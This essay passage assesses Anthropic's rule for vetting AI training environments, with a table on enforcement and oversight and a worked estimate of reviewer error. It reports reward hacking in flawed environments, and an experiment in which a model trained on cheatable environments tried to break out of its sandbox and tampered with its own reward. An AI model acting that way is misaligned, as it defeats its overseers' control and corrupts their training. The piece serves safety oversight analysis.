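Anyone can check a safety commitment by asking whether it has the four things a rule needs, whether people follow it, and whether following it reduces the danger. Anthropic's rule on training environments is a useful example because it deals directly with reward hacking. During the freeze in April, the company flagged problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, and allowed those environments back only after its staff had fixed them.

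| Question | Answer for Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Where can the work stop? | Before training, because a repaired environment needs a new certificate before anyone can use it |
| Who decides? | Human reviewers, but Anthropic doesn't say who has the final word |
| What does ignoring the rule cost? | The owner of a flawed environment can't use it, but Anthropic mentions no penalty for a reviewer who wrongly approves one |
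| Who checks from outside? | Nobody that Anthropic mentions, since the independent review it plans with METR concerns the incidents |
| Do people follow it? | Mostly, it seems, but reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms |
| Does following it reduce the danger? | Probably |

The last answer is based on an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. It didn't behave nearly as badly before this training, so keeping such environments out of training should help. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and 80 bad environments together may do more harm than a few that slip through.

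On this evidence, the rule is much stronger than the NeurIPS impact statement, because staff apply it while they can still change the training. The reviewers are its weakest point. Suppose the company has 1,000 environments, its monitors flag 100, and reviewers dismiss 30 of the warnings. If a third of those dismissals are wrong, ten flawed environments go into training. An outside auditor could find the reviewers' error rate by rechecking the 30 dismissals, without looking at the other 970 environments. Anthropic could then repeat its experiment with ten bad environments among 1,000 to test whether so few would teach a model to cheat.
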